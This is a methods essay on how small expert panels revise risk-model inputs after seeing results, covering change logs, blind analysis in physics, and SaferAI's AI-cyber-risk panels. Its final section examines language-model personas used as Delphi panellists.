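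Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic about sales.

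The difference between large and small changes may arise because planners make large ones when they have information the computer lacks, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when the figure just looks a little off. If the same is true of risk models, an analyst who moves an input from 0.3 to 0.28 because the curve seems slightly high is probably adding noise, while one who has discovered an outbreak should change the input a lot. The difference between upward and downward changes is a real example of lopsided correction, although a planner who hopes for sales may not have the same bias as an analyst who fears looking foolish.

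Later results were less favourable to the planners. In *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, Franses and Legerstee (2010) found that experts' adjusted forecasts at a pharmaceutical company were at best about as accurate as the computer's and often less so. Whether adjustment helps seems to depend on the company, and presumably on how much its experts know that isn't reflected in the computer's forecasts.

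Sales forecasting is only a loose parallel to risk modelling. Planners change the forecast itself, while risk analysts may change an input that somebody will use for another purpose. Planners also learn every month how accurate they were. An analyst who trims the tail of a ten-year risk may never find out whether that was wise, and so can't learn when to trust the feeling that a plot looks wrong. This suggests that adjustments to risk models do worse than adjustments to sales forecasts, but that is an inference, and so is any claim about how often analysts adjust risk models. The arithmetic of the lognormal, the three-step chain and the one-sided correction is certain, but it shows only what follows if analysts behave as assumed.

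An organisation that runs many elicitations could measure the effect directly by giving the same panel answers to a dozen analysts and asking each to model a quantity that will be known within a year, such as the number of infested shipments that a full inspection finds. Half of the analysts would see their model's output before settling the inputs. If they came closer to the truth than the other half, their surprise at the output contained useful information, but not if their answers merely clustered around what everybody had expected.

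## Rules for revising inputs once results have been seen

Analysts can't forget a result once they have seen it, so no rule can make their later changes to the inputs fully independent of it. Rules can still let readers see what the panel believed before the first run, what changed afterwards, and why. Much of the work of following them comes before anyone runs the model.

### Before the first run

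The analyst should first test the code on made-up inputs whose answer is easy to calculate by hand. For the pest model, inputs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 should give 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 5.4%. If the code mistakenly uses the chance that inspectors catch the pest (0.7) instead of the chance that they miss it (0.3), it will return 12.6%. The analyst can then fix the mistake without learning anything about the real result. Test values of 0.5 would hide this mistake because the two chances would be equal.

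Panellists then approve their fitted curves, including tail probabilities they didn't state themselves, before there is any output to influence them. Next, the analyst saves a dated copy of everything that determines the output: the raw answers, the approved curves, the code and the rule for combining answers. The rule is included because the mean and the median of the citrus panel's answers led to opposite decisions. Emailing the file to someone outside the team gives it a date that the team can't alter.

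Finally, the team writes down what output it expects and how large a difference would make it suspicious. A team that expects 3% might agree to recheck the model if the output is above 9% or below 1%, a factor of three either way. It then has to investigate unexpectedly low risks as readily as high ones. The guess can't influence the inputs because they are already in the saved file.

### Which reasons justify which changes

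After the first run, anyone may propose a change. The log records who asked for it, when, which outputs that person had seen, and the reason. The reason determines what the team may do:

| Reason | What the team may do |
|---|---|
| Coding or unit error | Correct it at once |
| Poor curve fit | Ask the panellist again without showing the output |
| Incoherent answers | Ask the panel again without showing the output |
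| New evidence | Ask the panel again without showing the output |
| Surprise at the output | Run an alternative and leave the main result alone |

A coding error means the model isn't using the inputs in the saved file, so correcting it restores the panel's judgement. Correcting a unit error does the same only if the record shows what the panellist meant. If a panellist may have answered per 1,000 instead of per 100, the analyst has to ask them which they meant.

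The next three reasons concern what panellists believe, which only they can say. The analyst may ask Elm whether a 10% chance that more than 60 in every 100 shipments are infested sounds right, but may not mention that a thinner tail would help. If three answers contradict each other, the facilitator shows the panel all three and lets the panellists decide which to change. New evidence goes to everybody in full, including any parts that would move estimates in the opposite direction, and the panellists then make new private estimates.

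New evidence is the easiest of these reasons to abuse, because a team that dislikes a result can keep searching until it finds a study that supports a different one. The log should therefore also record what prompted the search.

A surprising result is a good reason to look for errors, and the team logs anything it finds under its own heading. If the team finds nothing, the only remaining reason to change the inputs is someone's opinion about the output. The team can show what that opinion implies in a separate run labelled with that person's name.

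### A worked change log

Suppose the citrus panellists also estimated the pest model's three inputs, and the saved file gives means of 0.5 for arrival, 0.4 for getting past inspection and 0.3 for establishment. The analyst forgot to test the code. The log might then look like this:

| Date | Asked by | Last output they had seen | Reason | Change | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | | | First run | | 9.0% |
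| 3 March | Analyst | 9.0% | Coding error | Inspection was 0.6 in the code, now 0.4 | 6.0% |
| 5 March | Elm | None | Poor curve fit | Arrival from 0.5 to 0.48 | 5.8% |
| 6 March | Cedar | None | Incoherent answers | Establishment from 0.3 to 0.375 | 7.2% |
| 12 March | Analyst | 7.2% | New evidence | Arrival from 0.48 to 0.42 | 6.3% |
| 13 March | Director | 6.3% | Surprise | Establishment at 0.2, alternative run only | 3.4% |

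Cedar had noticed that most pests that get past inspection are hardy, which the panel had forgotten when it estimated establishment. New trade figures also showed fewer shipments from infested regions. The panel considered both points without knowing the output. The director, however, just found 6.3% hard to believe.

The agency's report should give 6.3% as the main result and 6.0% as the result of the panel's original inputs. It should also print the director's 3.4% and the mistaken 9.0%, each with an explanation. If the agency pays for extra traps whenever the risk exceeds 4%, only the director's figure would lead it not to, and the report should tell readers that this figure rests on one person's disbelief.

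### Tests a reviewer can apply

For each change, a reviewer can ask whether the team would have made it if the output had been wrong in the other direction. The analyst found the coding error because 9% looked high, so the reviewer can ask whether the team also checked the code for errors that lower the output. The reviewer can ask a similar question about the trade figures, because the analyst had just seen the output rise to 7.2%. If the agency downloads those figures every March, the change passes this test. If the analyst went looking for a reason to lower the result, somebody should also look for evidence that would raise it.

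*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes physicists who compare their result with accepted theory and look for a bug if the two disagree. They stop looking once the two agree, whether or not they believe they have dealt with every substantial bias.

Another test is to count how many changes raised the output and how many lowered it. Of the four changes the team adopted, the third raised the output and the others lowered it. If each change were independent and equally likely to go either way, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, six about 3% of the time, and eight less than 1%. A single discovery can justify several changes at once, so a long one-sided run doesn't prove bias, but the team should be able to name the discovery.

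The reviewer should also work out how much of the final answer comes from the changes, starting from the 6.0% that the panel's original inputs gave when run through the corrected code. The final 6.3% is only 5% higher because larger changes partly cancel. The curve correction lowered the output by 4%, Cedar's point raised it by 25%, and the trade figures lowered it by 12.5%. Without Cedar's point, the answer would be about 5.0%, so the reviewer should examine that change most closely. Percentages are better than percentage points here because, in a model that multiplies its inputs, each change has the same percentage effect regardless of order.

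If the team had adopted the director's figure, the estimated risk would have fallen from 6.3% to 3.4%, and this test would show that surprise at the result was the only reason for the drop.

### What elicitation guidelines say about adjusting judgements

Health care has a reference protocol for elicitation. In *Reference case methods for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) found empirical support for almost no choice of method, and they treated the points on which existing guidelines agreed as best practice. These six points include using five to ten experts and recording their reasons, but none covers adjusting judgements afterwards. Bojke and colleagues do say that expert judgements should be explicit and their use transparent, which is a good argument for publishing a change log.

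*Review of SEE guidelines* covers 16 sets of guidelines for structured expert elicitation. Two advise analysts against recalibrating judgements, for example by widening the ranges of an expert who seems overconfident, though one of the two allows adjustments that make answers coherent. EFSA allows other small adjustments if the analyst reports them back to the experts. The survey's categories don't distinguish changes made before seeing the output from changes made afterwards, although the later changes need much more scrutiny.

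The guidelines are more permissive about experts changing their own answers. Seven recommend letting experts revise during the session or straight after it, when they receive feedback, and three recommend repeated rounds. Two, by Cooke and Goossens and by Budnitz and colleagues, recommend showing experts the model's output from their values. Only two of the 16, both written for insurers, recommend documenting how judgements were updated, while ten recommend documenting the combined result. An analyst could therefore follow most of these guidelines and still publish a final distribution without reporting the one it replaced.

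### Showing experts the hazard

In US earthquake studies for nuclear plants, experts may revise their inputs after seeing results. The procedure is called SSHAC, for the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which Budnitz led after the dispute over the 1980s studies. The current rules are in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

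The larger SSHAC studies hold at least three workshops. Experts discuss the available data at the first and competing models at the second, then build a preliminary model of their own. At the third, they see the hazard this model produces and how much each part of the model contributes, and they have to defend their choices to a panel of reviewers. This feedback is meant to show the experts which parts deserve more work before they settle the final version. No expert has to change anything, and the NRC warns against using the feedback to artificially truncate a model.

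The reviewers comment in writing after each workshop, and the experts' leaders reply in writing. When the experts have finished, they check a document that lists every value and weight. The model is locked once this document goes to the person who runs the calculations. The final report must justify each element, including the models that the experts considered but gave no weight.

The NRC accepts that seeing results can bias experts without their noticing. It therefore recommends that the first workshop show only relative contributions, scaled so that nobody can read off the actual hazard. It wants experts to see the actual figures at the third workshop because they may need them to finish the model.

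A small panel can easily copy the first workshop's approach. In the earlier example where the panel was least sure about establishment, the facilitator could say that establishment accounts for 64% of the uncertainty in the output, inspection for 29% and arrival for 7%. The panel would know where to spend its time without knowing that the output was 6%. Showing the output is riskier for five colleagues than for a SSHAC team, because they have no outside reviewers watching them revise. If they look at the output anyway, they should print the preliminary inputs beside the final ones, since readers can't infer the earlier value from even a good justification of the final one.

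### Blind analysis in physics

Some physicists go further and hide the result from themselves until they have made all their choices. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example. Dunnington was measuring a property of the electron, and his result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to pick an angle of about 340 degrees and didn't measure it exactly until he was ready to publish, so he couldn't calculate the result before then.

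Modern experiments do the same with software. The KTeV experiment's program added a secret constant to the result and randomly kept or reversed the result's sign. The physicists could see that a correction changed the number, but not whether it brought the result closer to the value they expected. They first saw the true result a week before announcing it.

Roodman argues that agreement with earlier results does not indicate whether a measurement is internally correct. He describes a set of particle-lifetime measurements that looked suspicious only as a group, because they agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement just 1.5% of the time.

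Secret constants are of little use for the pest model, because anyone who knows the three inputs can multiply them in their head, but they could work for a larger simulation. The rules for what to do after the result is revealed are easier to adopt. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) calls a procedure fully blind only if the collaboration agrees beforehand to accept the result without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives a looser, unwritten rule that nothing should be changed unless people would think you stupid for not changing it.

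STAR, a large collaboration that studies collisions of atomic nuclei, published its rule in *Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019). After the reveal, STAR allows researchers to correct only "mistakes", which it defines as errors in arithmetic or unintended departures from the documented procedure. If they correct one, they also publish the result that contained it and explain the correction. Printing the mistaken 9.0% in the pest report follows the same principle. STAR also barred people who had to see the unhidden data, such as those who calibrated the detectors, from taking part in the blind analyses.

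Astronomers have published records like the change log above. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) prints its original blinding plan and numbers each change to it, with the reason. It separately lists changes made after the results were revealed, and dates the two reveals, 7 December 2023 and 18 April 2024. In *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026), the researchers dropped one group of galaxies that behaved oddly in the tests for reasons nobody could find. They did this while the result was still hidden, and showed afterwards that leaving the group out had hardly affected the result.

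Blinding can also fail, and the remedy is to disclose it. *UNIONS-3500 Weak Lensing* (2026) reports that its main authors accidentally saw their results in the final stages of the project, and that they found a bug after the reveal, corrected it and reran the analysis. It states that neither event affected their choices. Readers have to take part of this on trust, but the disclosure lets them know what to ask about.

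A physicist's detector readings stay the same whatever the physicist later learns, but a panellist may discover a real contradiction in their own beliefs. A complete ban on changes would therefore suit a panel badly, so the rules above let panellists answer again without seeing the output. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want other fields to adopt blind analysis, say researchers should test how well each method works rather than assume it does.

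### What strict rules cost a small team

Most of the procedure takes little time. Saving the file takes minutes, and a panellist who spends a minute on each of 12 curves needs 12 minutes. Asking the panel again takes the most time. At the mini-Delphi's pace of 23 minutes a question, reopening one input takes nearly two hours of combined work from five people, and someone also has to find a time when everyone is free.

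A team of three to five also has trouble keeping the output secret, because the analysts are often the panellists. One member can run the model and tell the others nothing until the log is closed. That person can no longer give a blind estimate, so their earlier answer stays in unless the question has changed. If it has, a panel of three has only two members who can give a new estimate. A better solution is to have a colleague from outside the team run the model, which requires only the saved file and an afternoon.

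One advantage of a small group is that fewer people can accidentally reveal the result. *The DECADE cosmic shear project IV* (2025), an astronomy study with blinded results, mentions its small team as one reason accidental unblinding was unlikely.

A team that can't do all of this should at least save the dated file and keep the log. Without the saved file, a reviewer can't apply any of the tests, because there is nothing to compare the final inputs with. If everybody has already seen the output, the panel can still reconsider an input, but the team should record in the log that the new answers weren't blind.

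### Whether freezing inputs preserves known errors

One fair objection to strict rules is that a team may end up publishing a figure it knows is wrong. STAR's physicists, for example, compared collisions of ruthenium nuclei with collisions of zirconium nuclei to look for an effect that depends on magnetic fields. Both nuclei contain 96 protons and neutrons in total, but ruthenium has four more protons and so produces a stronger field. The physicists therefore expected the ratio of the ruthenium measurement to the zirconium measurement to be above one. Their plan treated any difference in the number of particles produced as negligible for the collisions that mattered most.

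That assumption was wrong. *Estimate of a nonflow baseline for the chiral magnetic effect* (2022) reports that the ratio came out below one, mainly because the two kinds of collision produced different numbers of particles. Adjusting for this difference puts the ratio above one, but physicists still had to estimate other background effects before they could say whether the result was evidence for the chiral magnetic effect.

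The adjustment has a sound basis. Kharzeev (2022), in *Chiral magnetic effect in heavy ion collisions and beyond*, explains that both the effect and the background should look smaller as the number of particles grows. But the adjustment made a disappointing result more encouraging. Because STAR published both ratios, readers can see that the planned test went against expectations and judge the later adjustment on its merits. If STAR had replaced the first ratio, the result would have looked like a successful prediction.

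Freezing a risk model's inputs preserves the original estimate as a record, but nobody has to act on that estimate. An agency that discovers a mistaken assumption should present the corrected figure first and base its decision on it, and print the original estimate and the reason for the change alongside.

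## Small expert panels in recent models of AI risk

People who model the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use small expert panels because nobody has measured most of the quantities they need. The European Union's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI models to assess serious risks with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define these methods, and specialists don't agree on what they are (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Cyberattacks are among the best-developed subjects in AI risk modeling, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on panels made up of language models.

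In three papers from the research organisation SaferAI, a handful of experts supplied the inputs to risk models. The first, a pilot in March 2025, estimated a single probability. The other two, in December 2025, set out a full method and applied it to cyberattacks. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 separate risks, and those ratings are the study's results rather than inputs to a model.

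### Splitting an attack into factors

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, first choose a scenario with a particular attacker, target and type of attack. The expected damage per year is then

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Their companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine scenarios. The human panel worked on one, in which gangs of about ten professional criminals break into small and medium-sized firms, copy and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom.

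The analysts first estimated the baseline risk, which is the risk if AI gives the criminals no real help. To estimate the number of gangs, they started with 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger operators. They assumed that about a third were the right size, that 40% of those attacked firms of this size, that 40% of those both copied and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in by exploiting a software flaw. That left about ten gangs.

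The 90% range of 1 to 40 came from setting several of the assumptions low together and then high together. If the assumptions are independent, such combinations are rare, so the range is probably wider than a true 90% range.

The probability that an attack succeeds is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, as in the pest model. The best guesses for five of the steps are 60% for getting in, 50% for running the attackers' code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for spreading through the network, and 80% for carrying out the encryption. Their product is about 11%. If AI raised each probability by a tenth of its value, the product would rise to about 18%, so a panellist who slightly overestimates AI's effect on every step can greatly overestimate its effect on the whole attack.

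Each question assumes that the attackers have completed the previous step. Attackers who get that far are probably more skilled than average.

### Mapping test scores to probabilities

To estimate how much AI would help, the analysts linked each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. One benchmark, Cybench, has puzzles from hacking contests, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The other, BountyBench, uses real software vulnerabilities and has no reliable ranking, so the analysts had a language model rank the tasks and a human expert check part of the ranking.

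For each factor, the experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty. They were asked to assume that a given task was the hardest one an AI system could solve reliably (more than nine times in ten), and then to estimate the factor if criminals had full use of that system. This lets the model cover AI systems that don't exist yet, but it also requires the experts to judge what a system's success at a task implies about crimes committed with its help.

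The analysts still had to decide which task represented the best AI system of the time. On BountyBench, that system had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the analysts treated the system as able to solve only the 14 easiest tasks.

The human panel had considered only five BountyBench tasks, so the analysts looked for the hardest of those five that ranked in the first 14. They picked one that Murray and colleagues rank 13th in their explanation but 16th in their table. If the table is correct, they should have picked a task ranked 3rd under their rule, and the panel's figure for the AI of late 2025 is probably too high. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the paper prints the full ranking.

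### Nine experts, 50 estimates each

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. Murray and colleagues call them a convenience sample, meaning they were the people available rather than a random sample of the field. The panel followed the IDEA protocol. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, led the discussion online.

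Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they answered the four-step question and gave a reason. Over two rounds, that comes to 400 numbers per expert, compared with 160 for the 20 questions that Hemming and colleagues treat as a full day's work. The experts worked in their own time over weeks. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues put the commitment at up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

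To reduce the load, the analysts didn't ask about any step whose baseline probability was 85% or more. AI can raise the probability of such a step by at most 18% (from 85% to 100%). Skipping one such step is a sensible way to save time. But the increases multiply across steps, so leaving three at their baselines could miss an increase of up to 63% in the probability of the whole attack.

Two sets of answers looked odd. One expert gave a value only a third as large as the baseline, and Murray and colleagues suspect the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of difficulty, perhaps because of fatigue or because they thought AI made no difference to that factor. With 50 estimates per person, organisers need to check for such patterns between rounds and ask about them.

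The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some argued that AI would bring in new gangs by making the technical work easier. Others replied that the main obstacle was getting accepted by the operators who rent out ransomware, one of whom had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts were also divided over whether an AI system that is good at programming would be any better at negotiating a ransom. More benchmark results of the same kind wouldn't settle either question.

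The analysts tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38. Murray and colleagues take a low value as a possible sign of poor calibration, though they acknowledge that the whole group could be wrong. The measure would also penalise someone like Oak on the citrus panel, whose estimate was far from the others' because of evidence the others hadn't seen.

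### How the answers became a risk estimate

The analysts fitted distributions to each expert's answers, using beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions, a stretched version of the beta, for quantities. On each pass, the simulation picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions. This is the remedy described earlier for models that multiply several people's answers.

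The human panel's estimates imply a large rise in risk, but the average rise is above the middle half of the simulated results, so a few very high results must be pulling it up. These may come from long upper tails in every expert's distribution, or mostly from one expert. For example, if eight experts thought AI would double the risk and the ninth thought it would multiply it by 50, the average multiplier would be 7.3.

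Rerunning the simulation nine times, leaving out a different expert each time, would show which explanation is right. Murray and colleagues analyse how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, but not how much each expert does.

### Estimates from a language model

For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated AI's effect by answering as five invented security specialists in a single round. The analysts also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human panel's estimates as with the model's.

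The paper's broadest finding is that the AI systems of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This finding rests almost entirely on estimates generated by a language model, which one human expert reviewed for implausible values. In the other two scenarios, the risk appeared to fall. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to its narrower and more symmetrical ranges. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, as in the earlier lognormal example, so some of the apparent fall in risk comes from the shape of the distributions. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

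### A test of the reviewer

An outside expert reviewed each baseline model, and the analysts usually accepted the suggested changes. To test whether such a review works, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model and wrote false reasons to match. They warned the reviewer that some values might be false but didn't say which.

The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging. But the analysts had raised one figure from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. At 60%, the step would still have been a fifth too high, as would any product that includes it. The reviewer may have anchored on the false figure, a risk the cyberattack paper mentions.

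The test involved one person and errors of 20 to 65 percentage points, so it gives little reason to expect a reviewer to catch an error of 10 points. The published results also cover only the three false values, so they can't distinguish a reviewer who spots errors from one who objects to most values, including genuine ones.

### The pilot and its two camps

The pilot covered a single step, and its published data can be checked much more closely. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts for the probability that criminals who had already succeeded with a phishing email to a large company would go on to create and deploy working malware. They told the experts that professional forecasters in another study had estimated this probability at 25% without AI.

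Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven answered every question. The workshop lasted two hours. The experts split into two groups and spent 15 minutes on each of five Cybench tasks: seven and a half on a first estimate, five on discussion, and two and a half on a second estimate. The organisers later removed two people's answers. The table gives the second estimates of the five remaining experts who answered everything:

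| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Expert 1 (A) | Expert 3 (A) | Expert 4 (A) | Expert 5 (B) | Expert 7 (B) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40% | 32% | 45% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60% | 55% | 60% | 33% | 33% | 48% |
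| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70% | 70% | 75% | 38% | 38% | 58% |

Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought contest puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas making real malware means handling many connected problems at once. For the hardest task, every expert's answer was more than 11 points away from the mean of 58%.

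Murray and colleagues summarise the probability for an AI system that has mastered Cybench as 40% to 65%. The two groups' averages for the hardest task are further apart, at 38% and 72%.

On the fourth task, discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 points to 25. Group A's answers had ranged from 40% to 60% and now ranged from 55% to 60%, while Group B's two experts both settled on 33%. Either group alone would have looked like a panel close to agreement. The organisers had put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups instead of assigning people at random, so the gap may come from who was in each group or from what they said to each other.

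For the hardest task, removing any one expert moves the mean to between 54% and 63%. The experts split into two camps of three and two people, so the median depends mostly on which camp is larger. The median is 70%, but it falls to 54% if any member of group A is absent.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small. They cite the bootstrap study by Akins and colleagues for the claim that researchers can use small expert panels with confidence, but the study can't support it.

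Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each new task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Part of the increase is justified, since the question implied that a system able to solve a hard task could also solve the easier ones. On that assumption, nobody's estimate should fall, yet experts 1 and 3 lowered theirs on the third task. Expert 1 explained that this task was more tedious than creative. The order may still have made the overall rise steeper. Giving half the panel the hardest task first would have tested this.

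### Removing two people's answers

The organisers removed the two experts' answers after conversations following the workshop confirmed that both had misinterpreted the question. The organisers had already seen the answers by then, but removing them may still have been right. Answers to a different question are not evidence about this one, and including them in the average would have produced a number with no clear meaning.

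Misreadings are easiest to notice when they lead to unusual answers. Murray and colleagues mention that several experts worked from slightly different assumptions, for example about whether the AI system could solve a task once or consistently. An expert who misread the question but gave an ordinary answer might never have come up in those conversations. The organisers could have guarded against this by asking all the experts to explain the question in their own words. They could then have corrected any misreading and asked for new private estimates, as the rules for unclear answers recommend.

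Discussion may have corrected a misreading during the workshop itself. On the first task, expert 6 began with 75% and changed it to 30% a few minutes later. The table gives no reason for the change, but the new answer was in line with everyone else's. This expert's estimates stayed in the data.

A report of such a removal should include the removed answers, what each person thought the question meant, who noticed the misunderstanding and when, whether anyone checked the other experts, and the result with and without the removed answers. The pilot paper gives the number of people whose answers were removed, the general reason and the timing. Its table of individual estimates covers seven people. Two of them have no estimates after the second task, which matches the two who left early, so the removed answers seem to be missing from the table.

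These two people could have changed the mean substantially. For the hardest task, it would have been 50% instead of 58% if both had said 30%, and 67% if both had said 90%.

### What readers can check

The two exercises differ most in how much of the panel's work is open to inspection:

| | Pilot, March 2025 | Ransomware panel, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel size | Nine attended, seven finished, two removed | Nine of 43 approached |
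| First and second answers | Printed for seven people | Summary of the arguments |
| Spread | Visible in the individual answers | Described in words and graphs |
| Changes after answers were known | Two people removed, without their answers | None described for the panel |
| Sensitivity to one person | Not reported, but readers can calculate it | Not reported |

One of the participants the pilot names is also one of its five authors, and because the estimates are anonymous, readers can't tell which are that person's. Someone who helped design a study can be a good panellist, but marking their answers would let readers exclude those estimates.

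In the December method, the experts also see the combined results after the second round and may comment on them. Murray and colleagues don't explain what happens if a comment leads someone to change an estimate. A change log would record any such change.

The December panel's best guesses would fit in a spreadsheet with 900 entries, one for each of nine experts, 50 questions and two rounds. Publishing these and the ranges under codenames would let anyone check whether the large average increase in risk depends on a single expert.

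## Using language models as panel members

Experts for panels such as SaferAI's are hard to recruit, and long questionnaires tire them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are available on demand and can answer long questionnaires without fatigue. Several research groups have therefore tried using models as panel members, alongside people or in place of them, as Murray and colleagues did for most of their cyberattack scenarios.

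A panel of language models is much faster and cheaper to run than a human one. In *Scalable Delphi*, published in February 2026, Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round human Delphi takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Their rerun of the ransomware questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11. Analysts can also repeat such a panel whenever the evidence changes, and each run can start with no memory of earlier answers, which is impossible with people. But the panel loses independence, because copies of one model all have the same training data, while human experts may share only some of their sources.

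### A Delphi panel made from one model

The analyst first defines the quantity and collects the evidence, as for a human panel. The rest runs automatically:

1. The analyst gives a model five personas, which are short descriptions of invented experts. For cyberattacks, they are a network defender, a malware specialist, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
2. Each persona gets the same evidence and privately gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason.
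3. A mediator, also a language model, summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. It doesn't attribute views to anyone or recommend a figure.
4. Each persona reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
5. The software combines the final answers, using the mean for most single figures, the median when answers are skewed, and an equally weighted pool for distributions.

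### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz began with figures they could check, the success rates of AI systems on three sets of hacking tasks. Two were Cybench and BountyBench, which SaferAI also used. In the third, CyberGym, systems have to produce working demonstrations of software flaws. The researchers hid one system's score, showed the panel the other scores with descriptions of the systems, and asked it to estimate the hidden score.

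Estimates by GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. They missed by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average score of the other systems. When the researchers removed the names of the systems and tests, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one set and below zero on the others, so the estimates relied mostly on the models' existing information about the named systems. The models probably weren't reciting memorised scores, because they missed by 19 and 13 points when asked to recall the Cybench scores without any context.

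This is a weaker test of risk estimation than the correlations suggest. The personas answered only once, so the test did not cover feedback or revision. On BountyBench, part of the correlation comes from knowing that AI systems fix flaws much more often than they find them, and the correlation within a single type of task averaged only 0.71. Filling a gap in a table of similar systems is also much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up ransomware. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

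### Repeating three human panels

The researchers then gave the models the questions from three earlier expert studies. On SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of group A on average, while Opus was about 13 points away. Groups A and B were nearly 17 points apart, so whether GPT-5.1 did well depends on which group was right.

On the ransomware questions, the models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their quantities weren't. These are the median second-round estimates for criminals using the most capable AI system:

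| | Baseline without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The models' written reasons don't explain the gap, because both models listed much the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, but gave them very different numbers.

In the third study, Bamber and colleagues (2019) asked 22 specialists how far melting ice sheets would raise the sea. For 2050 under strong warming, both language models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' median of 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

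Agreement was closest near the baselines, which the organisers had given to both people and models. Estimates that start from 25% and move only a little will end up close together. Training data may also explain some of the agreement. The ice-sheet study came out years before the models' training ended, so they may have been trained on its results. The two cybersecurity studies came out afterwards, so the models can't have copied their results, but the experts had formed their views partly from published reports that were probably in the training data too. Agreement would then show that a model can reproduce what a field believes, which is useful but isn't evidence that the field is right. Newer models may also have been trained on the pilot's printed answers, so nobody can repeat that test cleanly with them.

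One disagreement came from a misreading. The ransomware briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the second figure, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two and started from about $165,000. The fifth Opus persona read the question as intended and answered $575,000. The mediator then reported a mean of $254,000 and one notably higher estimate. The persona cut its answer to $275,000 because "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom," although it had seen no argument against its reading. The fifth GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others were factoring in the chance of payment.

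### Why ten personas are not ten judges

Personas, which are meant to supply the variety that a human panel gets from its members' different careers, supply rather little. In the first round of the ransomware questions, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, and the difference between models fell only to 4.4. When the researchers replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the pilot estimates moved by two or three points.

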